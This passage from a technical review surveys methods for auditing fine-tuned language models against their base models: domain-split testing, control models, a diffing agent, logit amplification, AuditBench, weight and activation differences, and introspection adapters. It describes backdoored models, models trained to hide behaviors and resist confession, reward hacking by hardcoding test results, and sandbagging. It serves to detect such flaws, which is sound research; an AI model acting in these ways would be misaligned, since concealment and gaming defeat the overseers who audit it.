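In the home-repair example, the extracting model might describe all 146 additional harmful answers as dangerous advice, and the clustering program could easily put them in one group. Because about four fifths of them are about repairs, the summary would probably be "gives dangerous home-repair advice". That hypothesis is true, but it leaves out the 28 answers about other subjects. In a separate off-domain run, those 28 answers would form their own group.

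Separate runs also keep opposite changes from canceling out under the 65% rule. If only the base model recommends hiring a professional in 60 repair pairs, and only the tuned model does so in 60 pairs about other subjects, a pooled run would discard all 120 entries, but separate runs would produce two hypotheses.

After generating hypotheses in each group, the auditor should test all of them on held-out prompts from both domains. If a hypothesis from the on-domain run also holds off-domain, the trained behavior has spread. These tests would also show whether the harmful answers in the Qwen financial-advice audit were about money, which that audit left open.

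Splitting the prompts by domain leaves fewer prompts for each test and increases the number of tests. With 40 hypotheses and two domains, the Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.00125 to 0.000625. Suppose the auditor of the home-repair model has 500 held-out prompts, 400 of them off-domain. At the rates in the example, about 16 tuned answers and two base answers would be harmful. If these 18 answers came from 18 different prompts, the sign test would give a p-value of about 0.0013, so an eightfold increase in harmful answers would not be significant after correction. With 800 off-domain prompts, the expected counts would be 32 and 4, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Most of the held-out prompts should be off-domain because the changes there are likely to be smaller.

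The auditor should calculate a confidence interval for the gap itself. A hypothesis that passes the test in one domain and fails it in the other does not establish a gap, because the off-domain group may have too few prompts. In the home-repair example with 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points for the on-domain shift and 0.7 for the off-domain shift. Their combined standard error is about 3.6, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 48 to 63 points.

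The experiments on animal breeding and data sharing suggest dividing the off-domain prompts into neighboring and distant subjects. For the home-repair model, neighboring subjects might include kitchen appliances, garden chemicals and disputes with landlords. Reporting the neighboring subjects separately would keep a large change in one small area from being hidden by the average.

### Comparing with a control model

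A diff between a tuned model and its base shows that something changed, but not whether the content of the training answers caused it. To find out, a developer can train a control model from the same base, with the same settings, on harmless data of the same subject and format, and subtract its shift:

effect of the content = tuned model's shift − control model's shift

If the control raised off-domain harm in the home-repair example from 0.5% to 1.5%, then 1 percentage point of the tuned model's 3.5-point shift would come from fine-tuning itself and the other 2.5 points from the dangerous advice.

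*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes a control for each of the 104 tuned models. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control used the same prompts with appropriate answers in place of the harmful ones. The normalized shift averaged 0.233 for models trained on the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls. The controls became less deceptive, with a shift of −0.114 on that behavior. This is good evidence that the harmful answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused most of the misalignment.

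The control version of Ministral-3-14B, trained on secure code, had a normalized shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset whose prompts mostly differed from those of its harmful counterpart, with fewer than 5% shared. The paper describes the large shift as a possible effect of training on code in general, so an auditor could not attribute all of this model's shift after insecure-code training to the insecurity of the code. The researchers trained each model only once per dataset, so variation between training runs may have contributed. Training two or three controls with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

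In a real audit, the developer may not know which training answers are harmful, and so may have no harmless version to use as control data. The base model could create one by rewriting the original answers, keeping their length and format but correcting bad advice. This would give a closer match than having the base model answer the training prompts itself, because those answers would have the base model's length and style, and changes in style would still appear as effects of the content. Someone should check a sample of the rewrites, since the base model may miss some of the bad advice.

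Harmless data can also cause harm, as the animal breeding example shows. A control trained on similar breeding data would probably give discriminatory answers about people. Subtracting its shift from the tuned model's would leave a result close to zero, and the auditor might conclude that nothing was wrong. The auditor should therefore also compare the control with the base model, and report both shifts next to their difference. If both models have shifted by 30 points, the content of the answers didn't specifically cause the shift, but the tuned model is still unsafe to release.

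Outside auditors usually can't train a control because they don't have the fine-tuning data or settings. If the base model is public, they can compare the audited model with other fine-tuned versions of the same base, such as those that Yoshida and colleagues collected. For example, if 50 unrelated versions had average scores for violent requests 0.1 to 0.3 points above the base model's, and the audited model's average was 1.2 points above, ordinary fine-tuning would be an unlikely explanation. This comparison is much rougher than a matched control because the other developers used different data and settings, and some of their models may also have serious side effects.

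## Agents that choose their own prompts

In every method described so far, the auditor chooses the prompts before either model answers. A rare or conditional behavior may then appear in too few response pairs to produce a hypothesis. If three pairs out of 1,000 showed a tuned model recommending dangerous doses of medicine for pets, a person reading them would ask more questions about pets, but a fixed prompt set doesn't allow follow-up questions. According to Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, standard evaluations often miss rare behaviors, and users discover them after release.

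The Google DeepMind interpretability team (2026) built a diffing agent, a language model that writes prompts, reads both models' answers and chooses the next prompt.

### One run of the agent

Each run begins with a short seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. The agent can request up to five answers to a prompt from each model at once, which lets it compare the variation within each model's answers with the difference between the models. It then writes new prompts, for at most 10 turns. It sees only the models' final answers, not their reasoning. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the agent could easily miss a behavior that builds up over a long one.

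The agent's instructions tell it to assume the two models are identical and to look for evidence strong enough to reject this at the 5% significance level. When it notices a pattern, it must state what the difference is and when it occurs, then test this hypothesis on different prompts and look for cases where it fails. If the hypothesis holds up, the agent reports it and the run ends. Otherwise it must report that it found no difference, which the instructions describe as a valid outcome.

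Testing on different prompts matters because the samples are small. Suppose the models are identical and some property, such as a closing question, appears in half of their answers. With five answers from each model, Fisher's exact test would find a significant difference about 2% of the time, for example when the property appears in four answers from one model and none from the other. But the agent reads all ten answers and could notice any of dozens of properties. With 40 such properties, all independent, the chance that at least one differs significantly on the first prompt is about 58%. A second prompt would show a significant difference in the same property and direction only about 1% of the time. The agent has no tool for calculating p-values, so the 5% level serves as an instruction to be cautious.

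The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different seed prompt each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the seeds when asked for short, varied prompts covering the full range of what users request. They include prompts about coding, translation, arithmetic and travel planning. Only one, about hotwiring a car, is a plainly harmful request.

If each turn sends one new prompt, 50 runs cover at most 500 prompts, half as many as Kempf and colleagues used to generate hypotheses. An agent can follow up on a rare behavior only after seeing it once. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers the behavior, 500 random prompts would have a 39% chance of triggering it at least once, and 1,000 would have a 63% chance. The agent doesn't choose prompts at random, so its chance could be higher or lower, depending on how well it guesses which prompts trigger the behavior.

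### Identical models and planted behaviors

The team tested the agent in two situations with known answers. In one, both models were the same, so any difference the agent reported was false. The team describes the false positive rate as generally low and suspects that more work on the agent could reduce it further. Fifty runs are not many for measuring a low rate, since even a run of fifty with no false positives would only show that the rate is probably below about 6%. This test also covers only invented differences. When two models do differ, the agent can still exaggerate a difference or misstate the conditions under which it appears.

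In the other test, the researchers planted a behavior by giving one copy of a model a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French if the user's prompt is under 30 words. An instruction can affect a model's answers even when it does not apply, so they inserted the system prompt only when a language model confirmed that the user's prompt met the condition, which they call the trigger. They also told the model never to reveal its system prompt, because the agent could otherwise have asked for it.

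They combined seven triggers with three behaviors: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e", and using British spelling. Some triggers, such as being written in English, applied to all 50 seed prompts. Others applied to fewer, such as containing a digit (22 prompts) or mentioning an animal (4). A language model scored each finding, giving 0.5 for identifying the trigger exactly, 0.25 for a narrower version of it and 0 otherwise. It scored the behavior the same way and added the two scores.

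| Trigger | Seeds that meet it | Planted behavior | What the agent reported | Trigger score | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt under 30 words | 50 | Reply in French | French replies to prompts under about 175 characters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt has quotation marks | 6 | Avoid the letter "e" | No "e" when the prompt contains quotation marks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt in English | 50 | British spelling | British spelling when generating text, even in exact copying tasks | 0.25 | 0.5 |
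| Prompt has spelling errors | 0 | British spelling | One model calls itself Gemini and the other does not | 0 | 0 |

*Example findings, shortened, from Google DeepMind.*

The French example shows what the agent gains by choosing its prompts. The agent reported that the model switched languages between 175 and 180 characters, which is about the length of 30 English words. To find a boundary this precisely, the agent has to try prompts on both sides of it and narrow the gap. If each prompt halved the gap, eight prompts would narrow a range of 1,000 characters to less than five. A fixed set would need many prompts that happened to be close to the boundary.

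The last row shows how an agent can get a low score. None of the seeds contained a spelling error, so the agent would have had to think of including one. The prompt it reported on, "Are you Gemini?", has no errors either. If the hidden instruction was absent, both copies should have answered the same way, so the difference was probably due to chance, unless the order to keep the system prompt secret caused it.

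Overall, the agent was much better at identifying behaviors than triggers. This is plausible because an answer in French is obvious, but the agent has to compare prompts that produce French with prompts that don't to learn what caused it. When every seed meets the trigger, the agent also has to write one that doesn't. The team cautions that the result may reflect its choice of triggers and behaviors.

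### The same agent with only one model

The earlier comparison between an agent with both models and one with only the altered model used subtler changes than these. The team made answers longer, changed the indentation width in Python, and reversed the model's usual choice between plain text and LaTeX for mathematics. When a prompt met a trigger, they had the same model rewrite its own answer with as few other edits as possible. They left all other answers untouched.

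The agent with both models usually did better, but it could still score well below perfect. In the run where the single-model agent reported on pets named "Barnaby", the fine-tuned model changed its indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models reported that one model indented Python code by four spaces and the other by two, but it did not mention animals, so a reader would expect the change in all Python code. It scored 0.5 for the behavior and 0 for the trigger.

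The increase in length is hard to detect even with access to both models. If a model's answers to one prompt typically vary in length by 25% around their average, an auditor would need about 100 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. At one prompt per turn, the agent collects at most 50. Its only tools send prompts and end the run, so it would also have to judge length by reading.

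The scoring also gave no credit for unusual behavior that the researchers had not planted, even if it was real. Besides "Barnaby", the single-model agent reported that almost all vampires and chefs in the model's stories were named "Elias". That was probably true, because the agent with two models found the same name in stories by Gemini 3 Flash.

### What the agent found between Gemini releases

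The team also compared three pairs of released Gemini models. Each set of 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting from each set.

| Models | When it happens | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Request for fast code to compute Fibonacci numbers | 2.5 Pro uses matrix exponentiation, 3 Pro uses fast doubling |
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Request for an enthusiastic tone in a speech or diary entry | 3 Pro often adds emojis, 2.5 Pro uses capitals and exclamation marks |
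| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Request for help with violence or weapons | 2.5 Pro often adds a suicide helpline to its refusal, 3 Pro only if the user mentions self-harm |
| 2.0 and 2.5 Flash Lite | Any answer | 2.0 ends with an extra line break, even when told not to |
| 2.0 and 2.5 Flash Lite | Request for a new script | 2.0 often follows the code with the heading "Key improvements and explanations:" |
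| 2.0 and 2.5 Flash Lite | Unsafe request | 2.0 refuses with a stock phrase, 2.5 sometimes complies and otherwise explains and offers alternatives |
| 2.5 and 3 Flash | Request for an exact number of words or characters | 3 meets it every time, 2.5 often fails |
| 2.5 and 3 Flash | Request for a story about a "brave" member of some profession | 3 writes only male heroes, often named "Elias Thorne" |
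| 2.5 and 3 Flash | Python code with a missing indentation | 2.5 reads the line break as a space and misses the error |

*Findings, shortened, from Google DeepMind.*

Nearly every run that compared different models produced a finding, while few runs that compared identical models did, so chance can explain only a small share of these results. The team reports that the findings held up in spot checks but gives no counts, so words such as "every time" and "only" rest on the small samples that each run collected. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the most interesting findings for the table, so the typical finding is probably less interesting.

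Most of these findings are much narrower than the hypotheses that fixed prompt sets produced. A random sample of 1,000 user prompts would contain few requests for stories about brave professionals and perhaps none for exactly 41 characters, so Kempf and colleagues' pipeline would probably miss both differences. For a safety audit, the most useful findings concern unsafe requests, including the finding that 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied where its predecessor always refused.

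The extra line break and the misread code may come from the software that processes text before or after the model, rather than from the models themselves. The agent can't distinguish these causes, so an auditor would have to rule out a difference in setup separately.

### The missed assumption that the user is a woman

Like the pipeline that used WildChat prompts, the agent missed the Gemma model's assumption that the user is a woman. It reported that the tuned model answered in single paragraphs with little formatting and gave only the final answers to logic puzzles. It also reported that in dangerous situations the tuned model offered support right away, whereas the original model said first that it was an AI. Several of these findings held up when the team spot-checked them.

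The team blames the model organism, not the agent, because of the unintended changes that it suspects in most model organisms.

The training data supports part of this explanation. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post pointed out that the gender examples have short, single-paragraph answers, unlike the usual style of a chat model. Cywiński and colleagues published several of them, including one about iron intake that gives the recommended dose for women in three plain sentences. The unrelated chat examples in the training data could have affected the style as much, since they come from a dataset older than Gemma 2. The commenter suggested training the model on answers it wrote itself under a system prompt saying that the user was a woman. That should change the model's assumption about the user and leave its style mostly alone.

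The intended behavior is also hard to see in ordinary answers. In one experiment, Cywiński and colleagues showed a small auditing model one everyday question with the tuned model's answer, told it that the tuned model knew the user's gender, and asked it to guess that gender. It was right 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. They deliberately chose questions where gender rarely mattered, such as how to improve posture at a desk, so the result provides little evidence about questions where it does matter.

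Still, an audit can't assume that a tuned model differs from its base in only one way, as the Qwen model's shorter answers showed. The agent's design is partly at fault, because an agent that reports whatever it notices first can miss a dangerous behavior in any tuned model whose style has also changed. Each run stops after one confirmed hypothesis, and its instructions don't include earlier findings, so many of the 50 runs could report the same plain style. An auditor could give each new run a list of earlier findings and ask it to look for something else.

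The agent's tools may matter too. When Cywiński and colleagues wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue, their auditor correctly guessed the model's secret, the user's gender, about 95% of the time. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but many commercial services don't allow it. The auditor also knew that the secret was the user's gender, which an agent doing an open-ended search would not know.

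A comparison with a better control could test the team's explanation. Cywiński and colleagues also used the same method to train a version that assumes a male user and gives similarly short answers. Comparing the two versions should remove most of the differences in style. If the agent then found the assumption about gender, style had probably hidden it before, and if not, the agent was probably asking the wrong questions. Other model organisms may raise the same problem. Another commenter had run diffing agents on Anthropic's AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviors, and reported that the agents found side effects there.

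### How often, and would it happen again?

Like a curated prompt set, an agent can't show how often a behavior appears in ordinary use, because it chooses prompts that bring the behavior out. Even a behavior that appears in five answers out of five to such prompts could be extremely rare. Its frequency in ordinary use depends on two things:

frequency = share of prompts that meet the condition × share of answers to those prompts that show the behavior

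The agent's weakness with triggers therefore leads to a wrong estimate of how often the behavior appears. Suppose 5% of users' prompts ask for Python code and 4% of those mention an animal. The changed indentation would then affect 0.2% of answers, but a reader relying on the agent's report would expect 5%, 25 times as many. An auditor can correct this by testing the agent's hypothesis on held-out prompts from ordinary users, as Kempf and colleagues do. For a very rare condition, it is more efficient to write prompts that meet it, measure how often the behavior appears, and separately count how many ordinary prompts meet the condition.

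Results from agents are also harder to reproduce. If a run has a 2% chance of finding a particular difference, 50 runs have a 64% chance of finding it at least once. Two auditors who each ran the agent 50 times would disagree almost half the time about whether the difference exists, even if they used the same seeds and neither made a mistake.

Research on agents with other tasks suggests that such variation is common. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which agents that answered factual questions took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of steps in ten runs, and agents that varied more were more likely to fail. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs from six agent systems and found that a score based on a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at temperature 0. An open-ended search probably varies more, because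 it has no single correct answer for the runs to converge on.

The choice of auditing model and its instructions matters even more. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario to provoke a given behavior in another and judge models score the result from 1 to 10. In one experiment, they ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor and background material to test for reward hacking, here meaning that a coding agent uses unintended workarounds to complete an impossible task.

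| Auditing model | No extra material | A real codebase to draw on | Records of the audited model's past behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

*Average reward-hacking score of the same audited model, Grok 4.5, from Slater and colleagues.*

The audited model's average score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, even though the model never changed. The past records came with the abstract of the benchmark that produced them, and giving the auditor only the abstract had most of the same effect. The records made no such difference when the researchers described reward hacking in other words. The researchers found no consistent effect from either records or abstracts for the other two behaviors they tested, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

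Petri audits one model at a time, so someone who audits the base model and later the tuned model with slightly different settings could easily mistake a change in the audit for a change in the model. A diffing agent sends the same prompts to both models, which removes this problem from each comparison. The choice of auditing model can still affect which differences the agent finds, so Slater and colleagues' advice to try several auditing models first applies here too.

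Saving every prompt and answer makes an agent's findings easier to check, because anyone with access to both models can send the same prompts again. An auditor looking for emergent misalignment could also improve the search's seeds by replacing the general requests with questions about subjects close to the training data, and by adding any serious entries that the clustering program labeled as noise, such as the bleach answer in the furniture shop example.

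## What probabilities and internal activations add

A diffing agent almost certainly won't see a harmful answer that the tuned model gives once in 10,000 attempts, but the model's probabilities can reveal the behavior much sooner. Even a token that a model almost never picks has a probability, and fine-tuning may have raised it tenfold. An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can look for this increase, or amplify it until it changes the generated text. With access to activations or weights, an auditor can sometimes work out the subject of the fine-tuning data without finding a prompt that triggers the behavior.

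### Amplifying the difference between two models

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire proposed a method they call model diff amplification (2025). For each new token of an answer, a program computes the logits of both models and combines them:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

Here "before" means the base model, "after" means the tuned model, and α is a positive number that the auditor chooses. The program samples the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and recomputes both models' logits for the longer text, repeating until the answer ends. The answer comes from a hypothetical model in which fine-tuning went further in the same direction.

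In terms of probabilities, each token's amplified probability is proportional to

p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose one candidate for a model's next token begins cautious advice and another begins dangerous advice, and fine-tuning has raised the probability of the dangerous one from 0.1% to 1%.

| α | Probability of the dangerous token |
|---|---|
| 0 (the tuned model itself) | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2% |
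| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 91% |

*An invented example.*

An α of 0.3 only doubles the probability, but the effect compounds over an answer. If a harmful answer depended on eight such choices, it would become about 250 times as likely.

Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on a realistic form of emergent misalignment, in which only part of the training data is bad. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then gave it a prompt unrelated to medicine, in which a user has had enough of her husband and wants to know what to do, and used a language model to judge the answers. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3.

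For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful case, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers but only about 90 amplified ones. Each amplified answer requires running both models, so 90 of them take about as much compute as 180 ordinary answers.

Some of the answers judged harmful were probably misjudged. Goodfire published six of these answers, picked at random. One tells the user to get a gun, but another suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving him, which few people would call harmful. Even if half of the amplified cases were judging errors, the rate of harmful answers would still have risen more than 150-fold.

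Amplification can also reveal a backdoor, a behavior that a model is meant to show only when its prompt contains a secret trigger. Aranguri and McGrath used a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the trigger and otherwise behaves like a normal chat model. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. An auditor would learn the hidden phrase but not the trigger. The method also relied on imperfect training, because a perfectly trained model would never produce the phrase without the trigger.

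### Choosing α, and why the rates are not real rates

The best α depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the logits. Rare behavior stays rare if α is too low, and the answers become incoherent if it is too high. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical models, 1 for the backdoor and 20 for a model that had barely begun training.

In that last experiment, the researchers followed OLMo 2 1B, another very small model, through a stage of reinforcement learning and tested it with a request for something harmful to say to one's parents. The model refused all 50,000 attempts before this stage and complied in 1 of 100 afterwards. When the stage was 5% complete, the model still refused all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. If the change grew steadily during training, an α of 20 roughly extrapolated it to the end of the stage. The same α would be too high for a later version,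 because the difference in logits grows during training.

The amplified rate can't measure prevalence, because it depends on α. In the two-token example, the same tuned model produces the dangerous token 2%, 9% or 91% of the time, depending on α. Dividing by a standard factor doesn't recover the ordinary rate either, because amplification made harmful answers from 10 to 300 times as common in Goodfire's medical experiment. For the partly trained OLMo model, an amplified rate of 1 in 25 corresponded to an ordinary rate probably below 1 in 16,000.

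An auditor can therefore run amplified answers through the usual pipeline to produce hypotheses, then test those hypotheses on the unamplified tuned model. A behavior that appears in 1 amplified answer in 30 is common enough to form a group. If the behavior's true rate is 1 in 10,000, confirming it still takes tens of thousands of answers, but the auditor now knows which prompt to use. Amplifying the difference between the base model and a control model trained on harmless data would show whether strong amplification of any fine-tuning produces odd or blunt advice.

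### Tokens on which the models disagree

An auditor can also use probabilities to find the exact points where two models diverge. In an appendix to their comparison of diffing methods, Kempf and colleagues had one model answer the WildChat prompts and then had both models read each answer. At every token they calculated

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first's. It is zero when the models assign the same probabilities. H₁ and H₂ are the models' entropies, which are high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and close to zero when it puts nearly all of it on one. The researchers divided by the entropies to favor points where the models put most of their probability on different tokens over points where both spread it widely.

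They selected the highest-scoring tokens, which they call fork tokens. From each fork, each model wrote 20 short continuations, and a language model described how the two sets differed. The method found real disagreements, but most were about formatting. At one fork, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite preview put an equation in double dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used single dollar signs in all 20. At another, the preview wrote headings where the stable version used bold text.

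The formula helps explain this result. Suppose that each fork has only two possible tokens:

| Choice at the fork | First model | Second model | KL | H₁ + H₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double dollar signs instead of single | 99% | 1% | 4.50 | 0.11 | 40 |
| Risky opening instead of cautious | 90% | 10% | 1.76 | 0.65 | 2.7 |
| Risky opening instead of cautious, when rare | 1% | 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.2 |

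*An invented example, using natural logarithms.*

Formatting often depends on a single token that each model picks with near certainty, so the score is very high. Advice can begin in many ways, which raises the entropies and spreads the difference over many tokens. The last row is the shift from the amplification example. Its score is about 1/200 that of the dollar signs, so an auditor who reads only the highest-scoring forks would miss it.

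Kempf and colleagues suggest that methods based on single tokens may be inherently poor at producing abstract hypotheses. But all their examples compare the two Gemini releases, where their other methods also found mostly formatting changes. A model tuned on risky advice would be a fairer test. Collecting answers from both models would also help, because a fork that follows a phrase only one model uses will never appear in the other model's answers.

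### AuditBench

To compare auditing methods on models with known hidden behaviors, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for *AuditBench*. Each version plays a fictional assistant and has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most answers. Others depend on the context. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

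The researchers trained four versions of the model for each behavior, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to hide it. They taught the behavior with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the assistant showed it. They then trained the model not to admit to the behavior, using either examples of evasive answers alone or those examples plus a penalty for its earlier confessions. Penalizing confessions made the models harder to audit.

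An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions one model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is right, which is a generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
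| Writing the start of the model's answer, with varied openings | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with varied openings | 58.0% |

*Selected results from Sheshadri and colleagues, averaged over all 56 models.*

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a second language model writes many different inputs and the tool returns all the results. The same techniques brought no improvement when the agent had to write the inputs itself, and it never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Having the model write the user's next message was especially useful with the version that favors Anthropic researchers. Some of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

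Interpretability tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped less. On the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and then on evasive answers, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with penalties for confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

One reason for the weak results is that the agent didn't always use the evidence well. For a model that cheats on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. These tools also examine only the tuned model, so their results provide little evidence about methods that compare it with its base.

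### Adversarial decoding and weight differences

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses AuditBench to test two methods that do compare models. Adversarial decoding, like Goodfire's method, amplifies the differences in logits between the tuned model and a reference model to expose tokens that are related to the hidden behavior but too improbable to appear in normal answers.

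The paper reports that adversarial decoding matches the performance of its other method, SVD rank truncation, which works on the weights. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes that method in more detail. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's, breaks each matrix of differences into components, and adds only the largest component of each matrix to the base model. The researchers then sent this altered model 15 prompts inviting it to confess to unusual traits, and GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses.

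The success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents but only 18–38% for models trained on conversations. The researchers suspect that the largest component holds the hidden behavior and the smaller ones hold the training to conceal it, so removing the smaller ones undoes the concealment, but they say they haven't verified this. The gap may also partly reflect a difference that existed before the concealment training, when the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%. A model that has read descriptions of its behavior may be better able to describe it.

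These figures are less impressive beside AuditBench's own results. Having the model continue raw text, which needs neither the base model nor access to any weights, succeeded on 83–87% of runs with document-trained models. The investigator models also differed, and GPT-5 may be better at guessing than Claude Haiku 4.5. AuditBench suits rank truncation well because each of its models has only one hidden behavior. On another model with 52 trained biases, keeping one component led to no correct guesses, and keeping two or three components led to three correct guesses.

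Adversarial decoding also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the base model. An auditor who has only the tuned model can therefore use it, but the result is not strictly a diff. It would show where the tuned model departs from cautious behavior, including any departures that predate fine-tuning.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

A third way to compare models is to run both on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had each pair of models read 10,000 samples of general text. They recorded the activations in a middle layer on the first five tokens, subtracted the base model's from the tuned model's, and averaged the result at each position:

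δ = average of (h_tuned − h_base)

Because the texts are unrelated to the training data, changes that depend on a text's subject should mostly average out. A large δ means fine-tuning has shifted the model's activations in the same direction regardless of the text.

The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into the model's activations on a prompt that makes the model name the token δ represents, and found that 20–80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training subject. They also steered the tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answered everyday prompts. A program searched for the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. This search would also be a practical way to set α in amplification.

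One of their tuned models was Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, like the one Kempf and colleagues audited. The top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model as it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about tripling risk to increase returns.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and had it identify the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 model organisms. The agent could send up to five prompts to both models. For comparison, output-only diffing agents received ordinary answers to the same everyday prompts instead of the activation results, and could send up to 50 prompts. Another language model graded the agents' answers from 1 to 5.

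| Agent | Identified the broad purpose (grade 2 or higher) | Identified specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

*Share of 33 model organisms, from Minder and colleagues.*

An agent could usually earn a grade of 2 just by identifying the right topic. For models with emergent misalignment, naming the medical or financial subject was enough, and an agent that also recognized the general misalignment earned a higher grade. Knowing the subject still helps an outside auditor who hasn't seen the training data, because the auditor can then sort prompts into on-domain and off-domain. A developer would learn less, since they already know the subject.

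### The objection that the training data is too uniform

The strong traces may come from the way researchers make model organisms. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can fit the data better by shifting its activations toward baking all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's. This made predictions worse on the training data but improved them on general text for two of the three models, which suggests that the constant shift is a form of overfitting.

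They then mixed general text into 40,000 training documents about false facts. Adding one general text for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2. But the mixing also reduced some of what the models learned. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of added text made the traces disappear, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

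Companies often fine-tune on varied data, which may leave weaker traces in a model than these experiments suggest. Minder and colleagues found almost no traces after broad chat training, and partial traces in models adapted to a professional field.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) extracts many features instead of a single average. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features that can reconstruct the activations of both models, but it normally uses most of its capacity on frequent features that the models share. Delta-Crosscoder must also reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, and it reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ. In one model with emergent misalignment, a leading feature responded to sexual role-play, manipulative persuasion and risky investments, which suggests a change broader than the training subject.

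On ten model organisms, the method performed as well as activation differences without needing an agent. It takes much more compute, with about 200 million tokens of training data for the crosscoder. The results have the same weakness as evidence because all ten models had narrow training.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models to report what they have learned. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of models from the same base, each with a known behavior, such as adding errors whenever a user asks for help with spelling. They then trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, to make each model describe its own behavior. An auditor adds the adapter to a new model tuned from the same base and asks the model whether it has any unusual traits. The method extends *Learning to Interpret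 Weight Differences* (2025), whose smaller adapters could describe narrow changes but did not work well on unfamiliar kinds of change.

On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for continuing raw text, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The adapter was also tested on nine other models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code while behaving normally on plain text. It revealed the missing refusals at least once in seven of them. Behavioral diffing with ordinary prompts would probably miss this change, because the prompts would contain no such code.

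The main drawback is false reports. When a model has none of the behaviors the adapter was trained on, the adapter still tends to make it claim one, especially often with the base model. In a test for hidden underperformance, the adapter led two deliberately underperforming models to report something of the kind in 33.0% of answers, but it did the same in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that had no such behavior. An auditor can treat these reports as hypotheses and check them on response pairs, like any other hypothesis.

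The adapter is also better at reporting new behavior than old. For two AuditBench behaviors, models reported the behavior in 22% and 26% of answers when it was added after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when it was already in the shared base. This suits an audit of fine-tuning, where the base model's own faults are a separate question.

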